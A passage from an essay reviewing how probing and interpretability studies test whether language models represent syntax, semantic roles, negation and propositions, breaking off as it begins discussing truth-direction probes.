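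The structural probe tests whether a single matrix can turn distances between activations into distances in the sentence's syntax tree. The test could have failed, and for the random network it largely did. But even where it succeeds, the tree might be visible in the arrangement of the activations without affecting anything the model does. A more informative claim would connect the tree to how the model produces its output.

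### Grammars that generate the same sentences

Philosophers faced a similar problem with human speakers. Chomsky proposed that people have tacit knowledge of their language's grammar, rules that guide their speech although they can't state them. In 1970, Quine objected that different sets of rules can fit a speaker's behaviour equally well. One grammar might build "lawyers saved authors" by joining "saved" to "authors" first, while another might join "lawyers" to "saved" first. If both accept the same nouns and verbs, they generate the same sentences but give them different trees. If the speaker can't say which rules they follow, it is unclear what would make one grammar theirs rather than the other.

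The British philosopher Gareth Evans replied that the causes of a speaker's behaviour can decide the matter. He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine into a hundred sentences. One speaker might have learned a separate fact for each sentence. Another might know the ten names, the ten predicates and how to combine them. Both would understand the same sentences, but if one piece of knowledge were damaged, the first speaker would stop understanding a single sentence, while the second could stop understanding all ten sentences that contain a particular name.

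Martin Davies developed this idea into a set of conditions for tacit knowledge, which he applied to neural networks in 1990. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, sets them out and argues that language models can meet them. The main condition, causal systematicity, requires a single component of the system to help cause the right output in every case a rule covers. A network that had memorised each case separately would not meet this condition, even if it produced the same outputs. The inputs and outputs must also have meanings, and inputs that fall under the same rule must share a property that sends them to the same component.

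Causal systematicity offers the middle reading that Buder-Gröndahl is looking for. A model that followed the first grammar for "lawyers saved authors" would have a state for "saved authors" that played the same causal role whatever the subject, while a model that followed the second would have a state for "lawyers saved" that did so whatever the object. Both grammars generate the same sentences, but changing one of these states could show which grammar better describes the model.

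Davies himself doubted that networks could satisfy the last condition. A network's pattern of activity for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two patterns may share nothing that could engage the same component. Budding answers that the patterns don't need to match exactly. Language models give similar inputs similar vectors, and it's enough if these vectors lead to the same processing.

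For repeated words, Davies's objection is even weaker than this reply suggests, because a current language model gives "coffee" the same embedding in both phrases before attention adds any context. Budding's weaker condition is needed mainly for inputs that express the same meaning in different words. For those inputs, similar vectors don't reliably indicate similar processing. In the 2021 study of BERT mentioned earlier, "coach" was often no closer to "bus" than to "bicycle". The argument therefore depends on direct evidence that different wordings engage a common cause.

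Budding takes this evidence from a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues on the language model GPT-J. They edited weights in one of its middle layers so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. After edits like this, the model usually gave the new answer to paraphrases of the original prompt, while its answers about most unrelated facts stayed the same. Causal systematicity predicts this pattern, and memorising each prompt separately would not produce it.

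The edits were not perfectly general or specific, and Budding calls the evidence preliminary. Peter Hase and colleagues later found that edits worked about as well in layers other than those where the original experiment had located the fact. A successful edit may therefore introduce a new cause for the answer without changing the one the model had been using.

For questions about syntax, the larger gap is that the experiment concerns facts. All the prompts about the Eiffel Tower involve the same landmark, so an entry stored under that name could be the common cause of the model's answers. A rule of grammar has to cover words that are otherwise unrelated. Budding treats the evidence that language models learn grammatical rules as already fairly robust and does not test any rule against Davies's conditions. Such a test for verb agreement would need to find a component that, when altered, changes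 whether the verb is singular or plural after each of "keys", "lawyers" and an invented plural like "snades", without changing its tense.

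## The evidence for who did what to whom

A model can choose the right verb form without working out who did what. In "The author was saved by the lawyers", the verb is singular because the subject is "the author", although the lawyers did the saving. To find the agent, a model has to combine the order of the nouns with whether the verb is active or passive. Making "The lawyer saved the author" passive keeps the lawyer as the agent, while swapping the two nouns makes the author the agent without changing the sentence's grammatical form.

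The lawyer is the agent when "lawyer" comes first in an active sentence or second in a passive one, which are two of the four combinations of word order and voice. If all four are equally common, knowing only the order or only the voice is no better than guessing. Even a linear probe that receives both as separate numbers gets at most three of the four cases right, because no weighted sum of them separates the cases where the lawyer is the agent from those where the author is. This makes semantic roles a harder test than syntax, but only if the test sentences include all four combinations. Most sentences in ordinary text are active, so word order alone usually identifies the agent.

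### Edge probing

*What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced edge probing, which treats a semantic role as a labelled link, or edge, between a verb and a participant. For "Mary pushed John", the probe receives the activations of "pushed" and "Mary" and has to label Mary as the pusher. It condenses each word's activations into one vector, joins the two vectors and feeds them to a small nonlinear network. The probe never receives the rest of the sentence, so any information it uses about other words must have reached these activations through the model's own layers.

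The table gives F1 scores out of 100 on OntoNotes, a large collection of annotated text. Core roles, such as agent and patient, belong to the verb, while non-core roles include purpose and cause.

| Model | Core roles, embeddings only | Core roles, full model | Other roles, embeddings only | Other roles, full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 73.6 | 92.6 | 75.4 | 84.1 |
| GPT (2018) | 65.1 | 92.0 | 73.9 | 84.1 |
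| BERT-base | 74.9 | 93.6 | 76.4 | 85.9 |
| BERT-large | 76.3 | 94.6 | 76.9 | 86.9 |

Context raised the scores for core roles by 18 to 27 points, so the embeddings of the verb and the participant alone can't explain those scores. But much simpler sources of context do nearly as well. When Tenney and colleagues bypassed ELMo's layers and gave the probe the embeddings of two extra words on each side, it reached 80% to 90% of ELMo's performance on core roles. Those extra words often include "by" or "was", which helps identify the role. In Voita and Titov's later experiment, random layers above ELMo's embeddings also came fairly close to the trained network.

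### Plausible and implausible events

The words in a sentence often show who did what to whom without grammar. If a sentence contains "dog", "chew" and "bone", the dog is almost certainly doing the chewing. Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022) measured how common this is in *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*. They took verbs with their subjects and objects from real sentences, removed the grammatical endings, shuffled the nouns and asked people which noun was the agent. People chose correctly about 89% of the time in English and 87% in Russian. A neural network given a similar task had a median accuracy of 87% across 30 languages. Mahowald and colleagues conclude that grammar is necessary for identifying the agent in at most 10% to 15% of such sentences.

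The embedding scores understate this problem for edge probing. The embedding baseline has only the verb and one participant, but the people in the experiment also saw the other noun, which can change the answer. A traveller is usually an agent, but if the verb is "baffled" and the other noun is "map", the map probably baffled the traveller. If attention copies information about "map" into the activation for "traveller", an edge probe could infer the roles from plausibility, without information about word order.

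Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, examined the unexpected cases separately. They trained probes on BERT and GPT-2 to distinguish subjects from objects, using 864 of each from ordinary text. They sorted the test nouns into expected cases, where a probe on the word's embedding alone guessed the role correctly, and unexpected cases, where it guessed wrong. For expected cases, such as a chef who chops an onion, accuracy was high at every layer. For unexpected cases, the probes became accurate only after the middle layers. Average accuracy hid this difference because expected cases are much more common and kept the average high at every layer.

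Papadimitriou and colleagues also swapped the nouns in real sentences to produce ones like "The onion chopped the chef". The words stay the same, so a probe can't use their meanings to tell that "onion" has become the subject. In the higher layers, the probes classified both versions with high accuracy. The researchers then shuffled the words in each sentence, moving none by more than two places, and trained and tested probes on the results. Accuracy on the unexpected cases was close to chance, so the rough order of the nouns is not enough to identify the subject in such cases.

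This is good evidence that the models add information from word order, but the test concerns subjects and objects, not agents and patients. When "chopped" is active, its subject is also the agent, so a probe that detects only whether a noun is the subject would pass this test and still get the roles wrong in every passive sentence.

### Sentences in which either noun could be the agent

In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) varied roles and form independently in sentences where both nouns were plausible agents. They made four versions of each of 94 base sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author".

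| Version | Example | Roles | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | The attorney rescued the writer | same | same |
| Passive | The author was saved by the lawyer | same | different |
| Swapped | The author saved the lawyer | reversed | same |
| All three changes | The attorney was rescued by the writer | reversed | different |

They used a simple form of representational similarity analysis, the method from neuroscience that Roskies defends, which involves no training. Here each sentence had one vector, taken from the final full stop or, in BERT, from a marker that stands for the whole sentence. The similarity of two sentences was the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

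$$\cos(h_1,h_2)=\frac{h_1\cdot h_2}{\lVert h_1\rVert\,\lVert h_2\rVert}$$

If roles matter more than form, the base sentence should be closer to the passive version than to the swapped one. Denning and colleagues tested this on four models released between 2018 and 2023, without fine-tuning them. In all four, the base sentence was usually closer to the swapped version. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for how often this happened in the last layer.

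| Model | Swapped sentence closer than passive (% of sentence sets) |
|---|---|
| BERT | 95–100 |
| GPT-2 Small | 88–98 |
| Llama 2 7B | 77–91 |
| Persimmon 8B | 87–97 |

Denning and colleagues also asked 120 people to rate the similarity of sentence pairs from 1 to 100, and found the opposite pattern. People rated the passive version about as close to the original as the version with synonyms, and the swapped version about as far from it as the version with all three changes. The ratings covered only 24 of the 94 sets, but the models' results on those 24 matched their results on the full 94.

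Denning and colleagues conclude that syntax influences the models' sentence vectors more than roles do. Shared words could also explain the result. The swapped sentence contains the same words as the original, while the passive adds "was" and "by". An average of static word vectors, which ignores syntax, would give the swapped sentence a similarity of 1 to the original. The experiment shows that roles have little influence on overall similarity, but it can't show how much of the remaining influence comes from syntax.

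A second experiment used 1,200 sentences with 12 structures, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who the milk was given to by the man". Each structure appeared with both assignments of roles, and Denning and colleagues treat the recipient as the patient. When two sentences differed in one feature of form, such as voice, pairs with the same roles were more similar than pairs with opposite roles in GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon. With two or three differences, roles had no detectable effect in BERT, Llama 2 or Persimmon, and pairs with opposite roles were more similar in GPT-2. People rated pairs with the same roles as more similar in all these cases, though not unanimously (70.3% of participants did so with one or two differences).

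A measure of overall similarity could miss the effect of roles if they change only a few of the numbers in a vector. Denning and colleagues therefore trained linear classifiers to decide, from the difference between two sentence vectors, whether the sentences had the same roles or opposite ones. They trained each classifier on ten structures and tested it on the other two, repeating this for all 66 possible test pairs. Accuracy was below 60% at most layers, compared with 50% for guessing. It was highest at layer 5 of GPT-2, with a 95% interval of 59% to 67%. But it ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on the test structures, so what the classifier learned from some structures often didn't apply to others.

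The results were better for attention heads, the parallel attention operations in each layer, each with its own weights. Denning and colleagues examined the weights between the main words of each sentence in all 144 of BERT's heads. A classifier using only the best head reached 79% accuracy. It did almost as well on pairs with three differences in form (78.4%) as on pairs with none (80.1%). In most structures, the verb gave more weight to the agent than to the patient, whatever their grammatical positions.

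### How both results can be correct

The overall similarity between sentence vectors can depend mostly on the sentences' form, even when a probe can decode the roles perfectly. Suppose a sentence vector had three numbers, one for the words, one for the voice and one for who acts. Let the base sentence be $(2,2,1)$, the passive $(2,-2,1)$ and the swapped sentence $(2,2,-1)$. The base's cosine with the swapped sentence is 7/9, or 0.78, while its cosine with the passive is 1/9, or 0.11. Yet a probe that uses the third number identifies the agent every time.

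This explains the similarity scores but not the poor results of the linear classifiers, which could have found such a number. A more likely reason for the poor results is that Denning and colleagues gave their classifiers one vector for the whole sentence, whereas an edge probe receives the activations of the verb and the participant. The single vector would have to record which person had which role, and predicting the next word doesn't obviously require a model to collect that information at the full stop. The similarity results were much the same when Denning and colleagues averaged over all tokens or used BERT's activation for the verb, but they did not test the two nouns' activations separately.

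*Blackbird Language Matrices* (2026) reports more success with sentence vectors. A second network, trained to compress the vectors, learned to distinguish active from passive sentences and agents from themes (roughly, patients) in subject position, although it confused some of the patterns. Part of this success may come from the second network rather than from the sentence vectors.

The attention results show that the activations of individual words must contain the ingredients for working out the roles, because an attention head has no other input. The weight that word $i$ gives to word $j$ increases with

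$$(W_Q h_i)\cdot(W_K h_j)$$

where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the words' activations from the layer below, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are matrices that the model learned in training. Because this formula multiplies numbers from two words, it can combine voice with word order. Suppose the verb's activation contains +1 for active and −1 for passive, and each noun's contains +1 if it comes before the verb and −1 if it comes after. The product is +1 for the agent and −1 for the patient in all four combinations. Roles could therefore first appear in the attention weights, even if no single activation in the layer below contains them in a form that a linear probe could read.

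An edge probe might combine the two in a similar way, since it is nonlinear and receives both the verb and the participant. Part of BERT-large's score of 94.6 may come from a rule the probe learned from its labels, and another part from plausible events in the text. The high scores show that the activations of the verb and the participant together are enough to predict most roles in ordinary text. They don't conflict with the finding that roles in unfamiliar structures are hard to read from a single vector.

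Behavioural evidence also suggests that models learn the relation between active and passive partly verb by verb. Wilson, Petty and Frank (2023), in *How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?*, tested whether models that had learned to use a new noun as the object of an active verb could also use it as the subject of a passive one. The models did well when they had seen the verb in both forms during training, as with "spray". They failed when they had to generalise to an arbitrary verb, and tended to rely on word order instead.

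### Degrees of agency

Probing for agents also assumes that "agent" is a single category. The linguist David Dowty argued in 1991 that it is better understood as a cluster of properties. A typical agent causes the event, acts deliberately, is sentient and moves, while a typical patient undergoes a change. A participant in an event can have some of these properties without the others.

Tenney and colleagues also probed for such properties, using two datasets. With BERT-large, the scores rose from 79.6 for the embeddings to 85.8 for the full model on one dataset, and from 81.6 to 84.1 on the other. These gains are much smaller than the 18.3 points for core roles. One likely reason is that many of the properties depend on what kind of thing the participant is. A lawyer, for example, is sentient whether saving someone or being saved.

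In *On the Role of Semantic Proto-roles in Semantic Analysis*, Spaulding, Ahmed and Martin (2025) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to label the roles and properties of participants in OntoNotes. For each property, the table shows which roles GPT-4o assigned to the participants it had judged to have that property.

| Property | Labelled agent (%) | Labelled patient (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Caused the event | 90.5 | 6.0 |
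| Acted deliberately | 77.5 | 15.2 |
| Was sentient | 62.7 | 25.6 |
| Changed location | 29.6 | 53.2 |
| Changed state | 8.3 | 70.8 |

Apart from movement, this pattern matches what Dowty's theory predicts. Spaulding and colleagues infer that GPT-4o encodes something like the theory's hierarchy of roles. But these are written answers, which are only indirect evidence about activations. GPT-4o also gave both kinds of label in the same response, so one could have influenced the other. Some of its mistakes suggest that it relied on grammatical position. In a smaller dataset, half of the patients that it mislabelled were subjects. In a separate example about wineskins, it called "They" the agent in "They would break" unless the prompt also asked about properties.

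The graded properties behind semantic roles, such as causing and intending, give a concrete version of the "used within another structure" explanation. A model might represent these two properties separately and have no state for "agent". A probe for agents could still score highly by adding the two together.

### Role circuits

Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, trained four small models from scratch, the largest with 57 million parameters outside its embeddings. They tested how well the models could find the words in a sentence that answer a question such as "Who took a walk?". They froze the pretrained layers and trained only the embeddings and a linear probe on this task. The largest model scored 44.7 out of 100, compared with 26.1 when the frozen layers had random weights and 65.8 when they trained the whole model on the task.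 Pretraining therefore gave the layers something useful for the task, though much less than they could learn from direct training.

Griffiths and Musolesi then identified neurons, individual units within the layers, that seemed to respond selectively to agents. They set these neurons' weights to zero, then trained the models on the task. Scores for agents fell by 2.9 and 1.9 points in the two smallest models but rose by 1.9 and 14.4 in the two largest. Griffiths and Musolesi suggest that such neurons interfere with the task in larger models. Each of these figures comes from a single training run, although repeated runs on GPT-2 and Pythia showed a similar trend with size. Because the training came after the removal, the models could have learned new ways to do the task, so the experiment can't show whether the original models used these neurons to identify agents.

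In *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025) looked for circuits, which are sets of connected components that together produce a particular prediction. They compared prompts such as "The courier delivered the package to the", which calls for a destination like "office", with "The courier delivered the package with the", which calls for an instrument like "truck". They then estimated how much each connection in the model contributed to the right continuation.

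In Pythia-1B, the 20 most important components accounted for about 90% of the estimated influence for each of the four main roles. The method may partly explain this concentration, because Aljaafari and colleagues kept only the 200 strongest connections, which left circuits of 31 to 36 components. Different roles had largely different circuits. This could be because each role has its own mechanism, or because the model learned which nouns usually follow "to the" and "with the". Paraphrasing the location and instrument prompts changed the results little, so the circuits probably don't depend on one fixed phrase, but the prompts still signal the role just before the answer.

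The study covers eight roles, including time, location and beneficiary, but not agent or patient. A circuit for agents would have to pick out the lawyer in both "The lawyer saved the author" and "The author was saved by the lawyer", even though the lawyer's position changes and only the second sentence marks the agent with "by".

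## Why probe scores fall at the level of propositions

"The lawyer saved the author" and "The lawyer did not save the author" give the same people the same roles, but they contradict each other. A model could pass every test for word meanings, syntax and semantic roles without representing the proposition either sentence expresses. In published reviews, probes tend to do worse on propositions than on those other features. Language models may not represent propositions, but there are also more ordinary explanations for the low scores.

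### From concepts to propositions

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, uses an example to distinguish concepts from propositions. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in an AI system, the content could be "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Probes for the two concepts would succeed either way. A third probe, for "not", would help here but not in general. "The lawyer ate and did not sleep" and "The lawyer slept and did not eat" combine the same concepts, including negation, but they can't both be true.

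An internal state counts as a propositional abstraction only if it is the same, or nearly the same, for different wordings of one claim, such as an active sentence, its passive and a French translation. Which sentences should share a state depends on what propositions are. Chalmers mentions the view that a proposition is a structure built from concepts, which makes "2 + 2 = 4" and "3 + 3 = 6" different propositions. A rival view treats a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Both sums are true in every possible world, so they express the same proposition on this view. A model with separate states for the two sums would therefore fail the test on the rival view, but not on the structured one.

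The state must also be capable of being true or false, which the concept *lawyer* is not. And it must take part in logic in the same way whatever it is about. If $v(p)$ is 1 when the proposition $p$ is true and 0 when it is false, negation and conjunction work as follows:

$$v(\neg p)=1-v(p)\qquad v(p\wedge q)=v(p)\,v(q)$$

The remaining part is inference, such as concluding $q$ from $p$ and "if $p$ then $q$". A model that could negate claims about capital cities but not claims about lawyers would have learned something narrower than negation.

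Negation alone can make a linear probe fail. Suppose one number in an activation records whether the lawyer saved the author, and another records whether the sentence about it contains "not". The sentence is true when exactly one of these holds. No weighted sum of the two numbers gets all four combinations right, as with word order and voice in the case of agents. A linear probe for the sentence's truth can succeed only if the model has already combined the two numbers.

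Chalmers also separates a proposition from the attitude a system takes to it. A system that represents the proposition that a war breaks out might believe it, have it as a goal or suppose it for the sake of argument. A probe that identified the proposition perfectly would still not show which of these attitudes the system takes.

A researcher can't avoid these problems by looking for one feature per proposition. Chalmers discusses a sparse autoencoder with 34 million features, which Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. But 1,000 nouns and 100 verbs are enough to form 100 million sentences of the form "The lawyer saved the author". Some features may stand for whole propositions, but Chalmers rules out that all propositions are encoded this way. A model that represents propositions must build most of them from parts, so a probe has to detect how the parts combine as well as which ones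 are present.

### Marro's four levels of meaning

In *Probing for Compositionality in LLMs*, a short 2025 conference paper, Marro collected 21 probing studies and sorted their results into four levels of meaning. The table summarizes the findings.

| Score | Words | Between syntax and semantics | Propositions | Discourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (F1 above 90, no conflicting results) | entities | constituents, semantic roles, properties of predicates | none | none |
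| Moderate (70 to 90, some conflicting results) | relations between words | tense and inflection | none | figures of speech, status of information |
| Fair (below 70, conflicting results) | none | grammatical relations, coreference, properties of predicates | logical operators | speech acts, organisation of discourse |
| Poor (below 60) | none | negation, grasp of events | monotonicity, odd word out | large-scale structure |

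Monotonicity concerns which replacements preserve truth. Replacing "lawyers" with "people" keeps "Some lawyers slept" true if it was true before, but a true "No lawyers slept" may become false.

Marro offers two interpretations of this pattern. Language models may lack the competence that formal theories of meaning describe, or they may produce similar behaviour without symbolic computation.

The column for propositions gives little support to either reading. It covers five studies from 2019 to 2022, and one of them tested whether a probe could detect that a word in a sentence had been replaced, which has little to do with logic. Marro puts negation in a different column, although negating a sentence changes the proposition it expresses. Moving negation to the propositions column would add another poor result but not another study, because the negation results come from Chen and Gao (2022),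 as do the monotonicity results already in that column.

"Properties of predicates" appears twice in the table because both Tenney and colleagues and Chen and Gao tested for them. Tenney and colleagues' edge probes did well, while Chen and Gao's probes, which had a different design, did only fairly well. The models' supposed knowledge is the same in both rows, so the gap may well come from the probes or the data. Whatever caused it could also have lowered the scores for negation and monotonicity.

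One of the studies behind the "fair" rating for logical operators gives little evidence about large language models. In *AND does not mean OR*, Traylor, Feiman and Pavlick (2021) trained small models from scratch on 100,000 formulas of propositional logic. AND, OR and NOT each had five interchangeable symbols. Traylor and colleagues picked one symbol per operator as an example, then assigned every other symbol to the example with the most similar embedding. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

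They repeated this with four kinds of training text:

- formulas that only had to be grammatical
- formulas that could be true in at least one situation
- the shortest formulas that distinguished certain situations from others
- formulas followed by a list of the truth values of their variables

The models nearly always separated NOT from the other operators, probably because NOT applies to one formula and the others join two. Only one model, a small transformer trained on the formulas with truth values, completely separated AND from OR. The failure to separate them is unsurprising in models trained on text that only had to be grammatical, since AND and OR can occur in exactly the same places in that text. The largest model had 545,000 parameters, less than a ten-thousandth as many as Llama-3.1-8B. Traylor and colleagues also probed only the embeddings, and they concede that the models may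 distinguish the operators in higher layers.

### Larger surveys

*Holmes*, a much larger benchmark published in 2024 by Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, found a similar decline. It tested 59 language models on 208 datasets, using linear probes on each model's last layer. Scores were higher for word forms and syntax than for semantics, reasoning and discourse. Waldis and colleagues suggest that grammar often depends on neighbouring words, while the other categories require information from a wider stretch of text.

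The benchmark's reasoning category tests propositions only indirectly. One of its tasks is to detect whether a sentence is negated, which a probe can often do by finding "not", without any information about how the negation affects the sentence's truth. Still, the category does seem to measure something useful. Models that ranked highly on it also tended to rank highly on OpenLLM, a set of tests that score models' answers (rank correlation 0.78). Larger models probably do better on both, which could explain much of the correlation.

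*Holmes* also shows why fixed thresholds like Marro's can mislead. Macro F1, which gives rare labels as much weight as common ones, was around 0.3 for datasets with many possible labels, such as those for part-of-speech tagging, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for yes-or-no tasks. On Marro's scale, the part-of-speech result would count as "poor", although the finding that probes can recover parts of speech is one of the best supported in the field. A lower score for propositions than for words is hard to interpret unless the two tasks have similar labels and baselines.

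*Processing and Representation of Linguistic Properties in Large Language Models*, a March 2026 review by Rocchetti and Ferrara, also concludes that models encode grammar better than meaning. But the review takes this result from *Holmes*, so it adds no independent support.

A third survey, *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), found no such decline. It reviewed 337 articles on what language models know about syntax, which it defined broadly enough to include negation. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported finding the information they were looking for, and this share differed little from one phenomenon to another. The models' behaviour did differ, with below-average accuracy on negation and on words like "ever", which usually need a negative context.

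The surveys don't necessarily conflict. Graichen and colleagues recorded whether each study reported success, while Marro and *Holmes* compared scores, and a study can report success with a modest score. The 85% may also be inflated, because journals and conferences are more likely to publish positive results. Graichen and colleagues found few studies of negation, and 58% of the results in their database came from BERT and its variants. The evidence for a decline is therefore weakest for current models and for the logical operations that matter most to propositions.

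### When failure is evidence

Marro argues that negative results are more informative than positive ones. A probe can succeed by using information that the model does not use, but if it does not detect a computation, the model probably did not perform it. Marro is right about successful probes, and most of the six explanations are versions of that point. But we can draw Marro's conclusion from a failed probe only if the probe would probably have detected the computation had it been there.

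How strongly a probe's failure supports the absence of a property depends on how often the probe succeeds when the property is present. Suppose a probe fails 95% of the time when a model lacks a property and succeeds 95% of the time when the model has it. Someone who was 50% confident that the property is absent should become 95% confident after a failure. If the probe succeeds only 40% of the time when the model has the property, that person's confidence should rise only to 61%.

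*Holmes* includes a case where a low probe score does not indicate low ability. On the most common words, probes for parts of speech were more accurate and more consistent with BERT than with Llama-2, even though BERT has 110 million parameters and the largest Llama-2 model has 70 billion. BERT's activation for a word reflects the words on both sides, but Llama-2's reflects only the word itself and those before it. At "the" in "the lawyer", for example, Llama-2 hasn't processed "lawyer" yet, so its lower score doesn't mean that it knows less about nouns and verbs.

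Probe scores also depend on the layer. In 56 studies that reported where probes for syntax worked best, Graichen and colleagues found that the middle layers were most often the best. *Holmes* used only the last layer, so it may have missed information that was easier to read in earlier layers. Accuracy also depends on the token, as the Qwen3 probes showed, and a weak signal could disappear entirely at the wrong token.

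The data can also lower probe scores. Waldis and colleagues attribute some very low scores to small samples or to tasks too hard for every model. Probes for propositions are especially prone to this problem, because a fair dataset has to vary wording, truth and negation independently, and the probe must learn the combination from whatever examples remain.

Rocchetti and Ferrara interpret a failed probe more carefully, saying that the information may be absent or the probe may be unable to access it. A failure is strong evidence of absence when the same probe, trained on similar data, finds an equally complex property that the model is known to have.

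### Simple features take up more room

Even when a model has learned two properties equally well, one can be much more prominent in its activations. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on lists of 32 binary digits. Each network had to report an easy feature, the value $A$ of one digit, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other digits was odd:

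$$f_{\text{easy}}=A\qquad f_{\text{hard}}=(W+X+Y+Z)\bmod 2$$

The networks learned to report both with perfect accuracy on new lists. Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in the activations each feature accounted for, just before the output:

$$R_f^2=1-\frac{\sum_i\lVert W_f f_i-h_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i\lVert h_i\rVert^2}$$

Here $h_i$ is the activation for list $i$ after subtracting the average activation, $f_i$ is the feature's value, and $W_f$ gives the best linear prediction of the activation from that value. The easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variation and the hard one for about 5%.

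This is partly because networks learn easy features first. When Lampinen and colleagues taught the hard feature before the easy one, the gap between them narrowed but did not close. Networks can also compute a hard feature in more ways than an easy one, so its traces can be spread over several patterns of activity. The bias appeared in transformers too, although the details depended on the task and training method.

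Truth under negation resembles the hard feature. Each "not" that applies to a whole claim reverses its truth value, so the result depends on whether the number of negations is odd or even. If language models learn such properties late and represent them weakly, the topic and vocabulary of a sentence could account for most of the variation in its activations, and the proposition for very little. This is an analogy, not a finding about language models.

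*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) explains which methods are most at risk of missing the hard feature. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions with the most variation, shows two clear clusters for the easy feature and almost no sign of the hard one. Representational similarity analysis makes a network that computes both features look nearly the same as one that computes only the easy feature. The same effect could explain why the form of a sentence outweighed its semantic roles in Denning and colleagues' similarity scores.

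A trained probe is less vulnerable to this bias. In Lampinen and colleagues' networks, the final step is itself a linear classifier, and it classifies the hard feature perfectly, so a linear probe at the same layer could too, given enough data. The bias can't explain every failed probe, but it makes failure more likely when training examples are scarce or the activations contain a lot of unrelated variation.

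Lampinen and colleagues also describe an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The intermediate results are correct but hard to read without the key. This shows that a system can compute with information that no simple probe would find, though there is no reason to think that language models have learned anything like homomorphic encryption.

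### Negation by another route

Recent studies of negation look inside the model and provide more specific results for Marro's two readings to explain. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models unfinished sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and compared the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect answer, such as "mammal" and "frog". Llama-3.1-8B preferred the correct answer for 95.2% of the sentences without "not" but only 50.5% of those with it, about what guessing would produce. But adding "not" shifted the model's preference in the right direction in 97.4% of cases, often not far enough for it to prefer the correct answer.

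Zhou and colleagues traced part of the problem to attention in the later layers, which promotes words that often occur with "amphibian". Disabling attention from a suitable layer onwards raised accuracy to 67.8%. Someone who judged the model only by its answers would have missed most of its sensitivity to negation.

The same experiments show that a negation probe's accuracy can depend on the layer. At the embedding layer, the vector for "amphibian" is the same with or without "not", so a probe there can do no better than chance. By layer 4, a linear classifier could tell the two cases apart almost perfectly. But this shows only that attention has copied information about "not" to the next phrase, not that the model represents a negated proposition.

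Around layer 14, attention seems to move information to the end of the sentence that is closer to the meaning of the negated phrase. For "not a gas", it promoted the word "solid". In more than 80% of the examples, another language model judged at least one promoted word to be related to the negated phrase. This test is easy to pass because it considered ten words at each of nine layers. "Solid" is also only one alternative to "gas", so the model may have learned typical opposites rather than an operation that works on any claim.

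In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found a similar mechanism with ordinary questions. They asked models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then "What is not the capital of Spain?". When a model answered the original question correctly, it often gave the same answer to the negated one. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in about 40% of cases, GPT-5.6 Luna in 52% and Llama-3.1-8B in 71%. The models may have repeated some answers because they treated the "not" as a mistake, since few people ask what is not the capital of Spain.

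Yoon and colleagues found that, in four open models, negation shifts the activation at the end of the question in a similar direction whatever the topic. In one of Google's Gemma models, subtracting this shift restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. When the question is negated, later layers retrieve the original answer, such as "Madrid", less strongly, keep the information that the answer should be a city, and promote a default alternative such as "Paris".

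This is a concrete version of Marro's second reading. The model can answer correctly without a state that represents the proposition that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and without an operation that negates it. The mechanism also explains why models repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident of it, although knowing the answer should make it easier to exclude. If "Madrid" starts with strong support, the suppression is more likely to be too weak to overcome it.

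The shared direction shows that part of the mechanism is general, which is one requirement for propositional abstraction. But these experiments examine how a model chooses a single answer, so they do not show whether it can negate a claim, join it to another and draw a conclusion from the result.

Some language models can do logic in writing. In 2026, models have produced long mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and these proofs require extensive negation, conjunction and inference. If Marro's first reading means that language models can't do logic, it is false for the best models of 2026.

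These proofs don't establish that a model has an internal state for each proposition. The model can write a proposition down, use attention to retrieve it later and correct a step that Lean rejects, so it may rely partly on the text and the checker instead of on such states. This would fit Marro's second reading. Alternatively, current models may have propositional states that the right probe would find. The low scores in Marro's review don't rule this out, because the studies of propositions that produced them predate these models by at least four years.

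## Probing for truth, binding and states of the world

Other researchers have looked for propositions more directly than the studies in Marro's review did. They probe for the truth of a statement, for which attribute belongs to which person, and for the state of the situation a text describes. These probes do much better, but each result still has a rival explanation.

### Finding a truth direction

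In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks as probes to separate true statements from false ones, using activations from OPT-6.7B, a language model from Meta. Their 6,084 statements covered six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They tested each probe on a topic missing from its training data. The probes did well, so they had apparently found something more general than facts about one subject.

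Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used simpler statements and a simpler probe. They gave models from the Llama 2 family sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and recorded the activation at the full stop. Their truth direction $\theta$ is the difference between the average activation for true statements, $\mu_+$, and the average for false ones, $\mu_-$:

$$\theta=\mu_+-\mu_-\qquad P(\text{true}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta\cdot h}}$$

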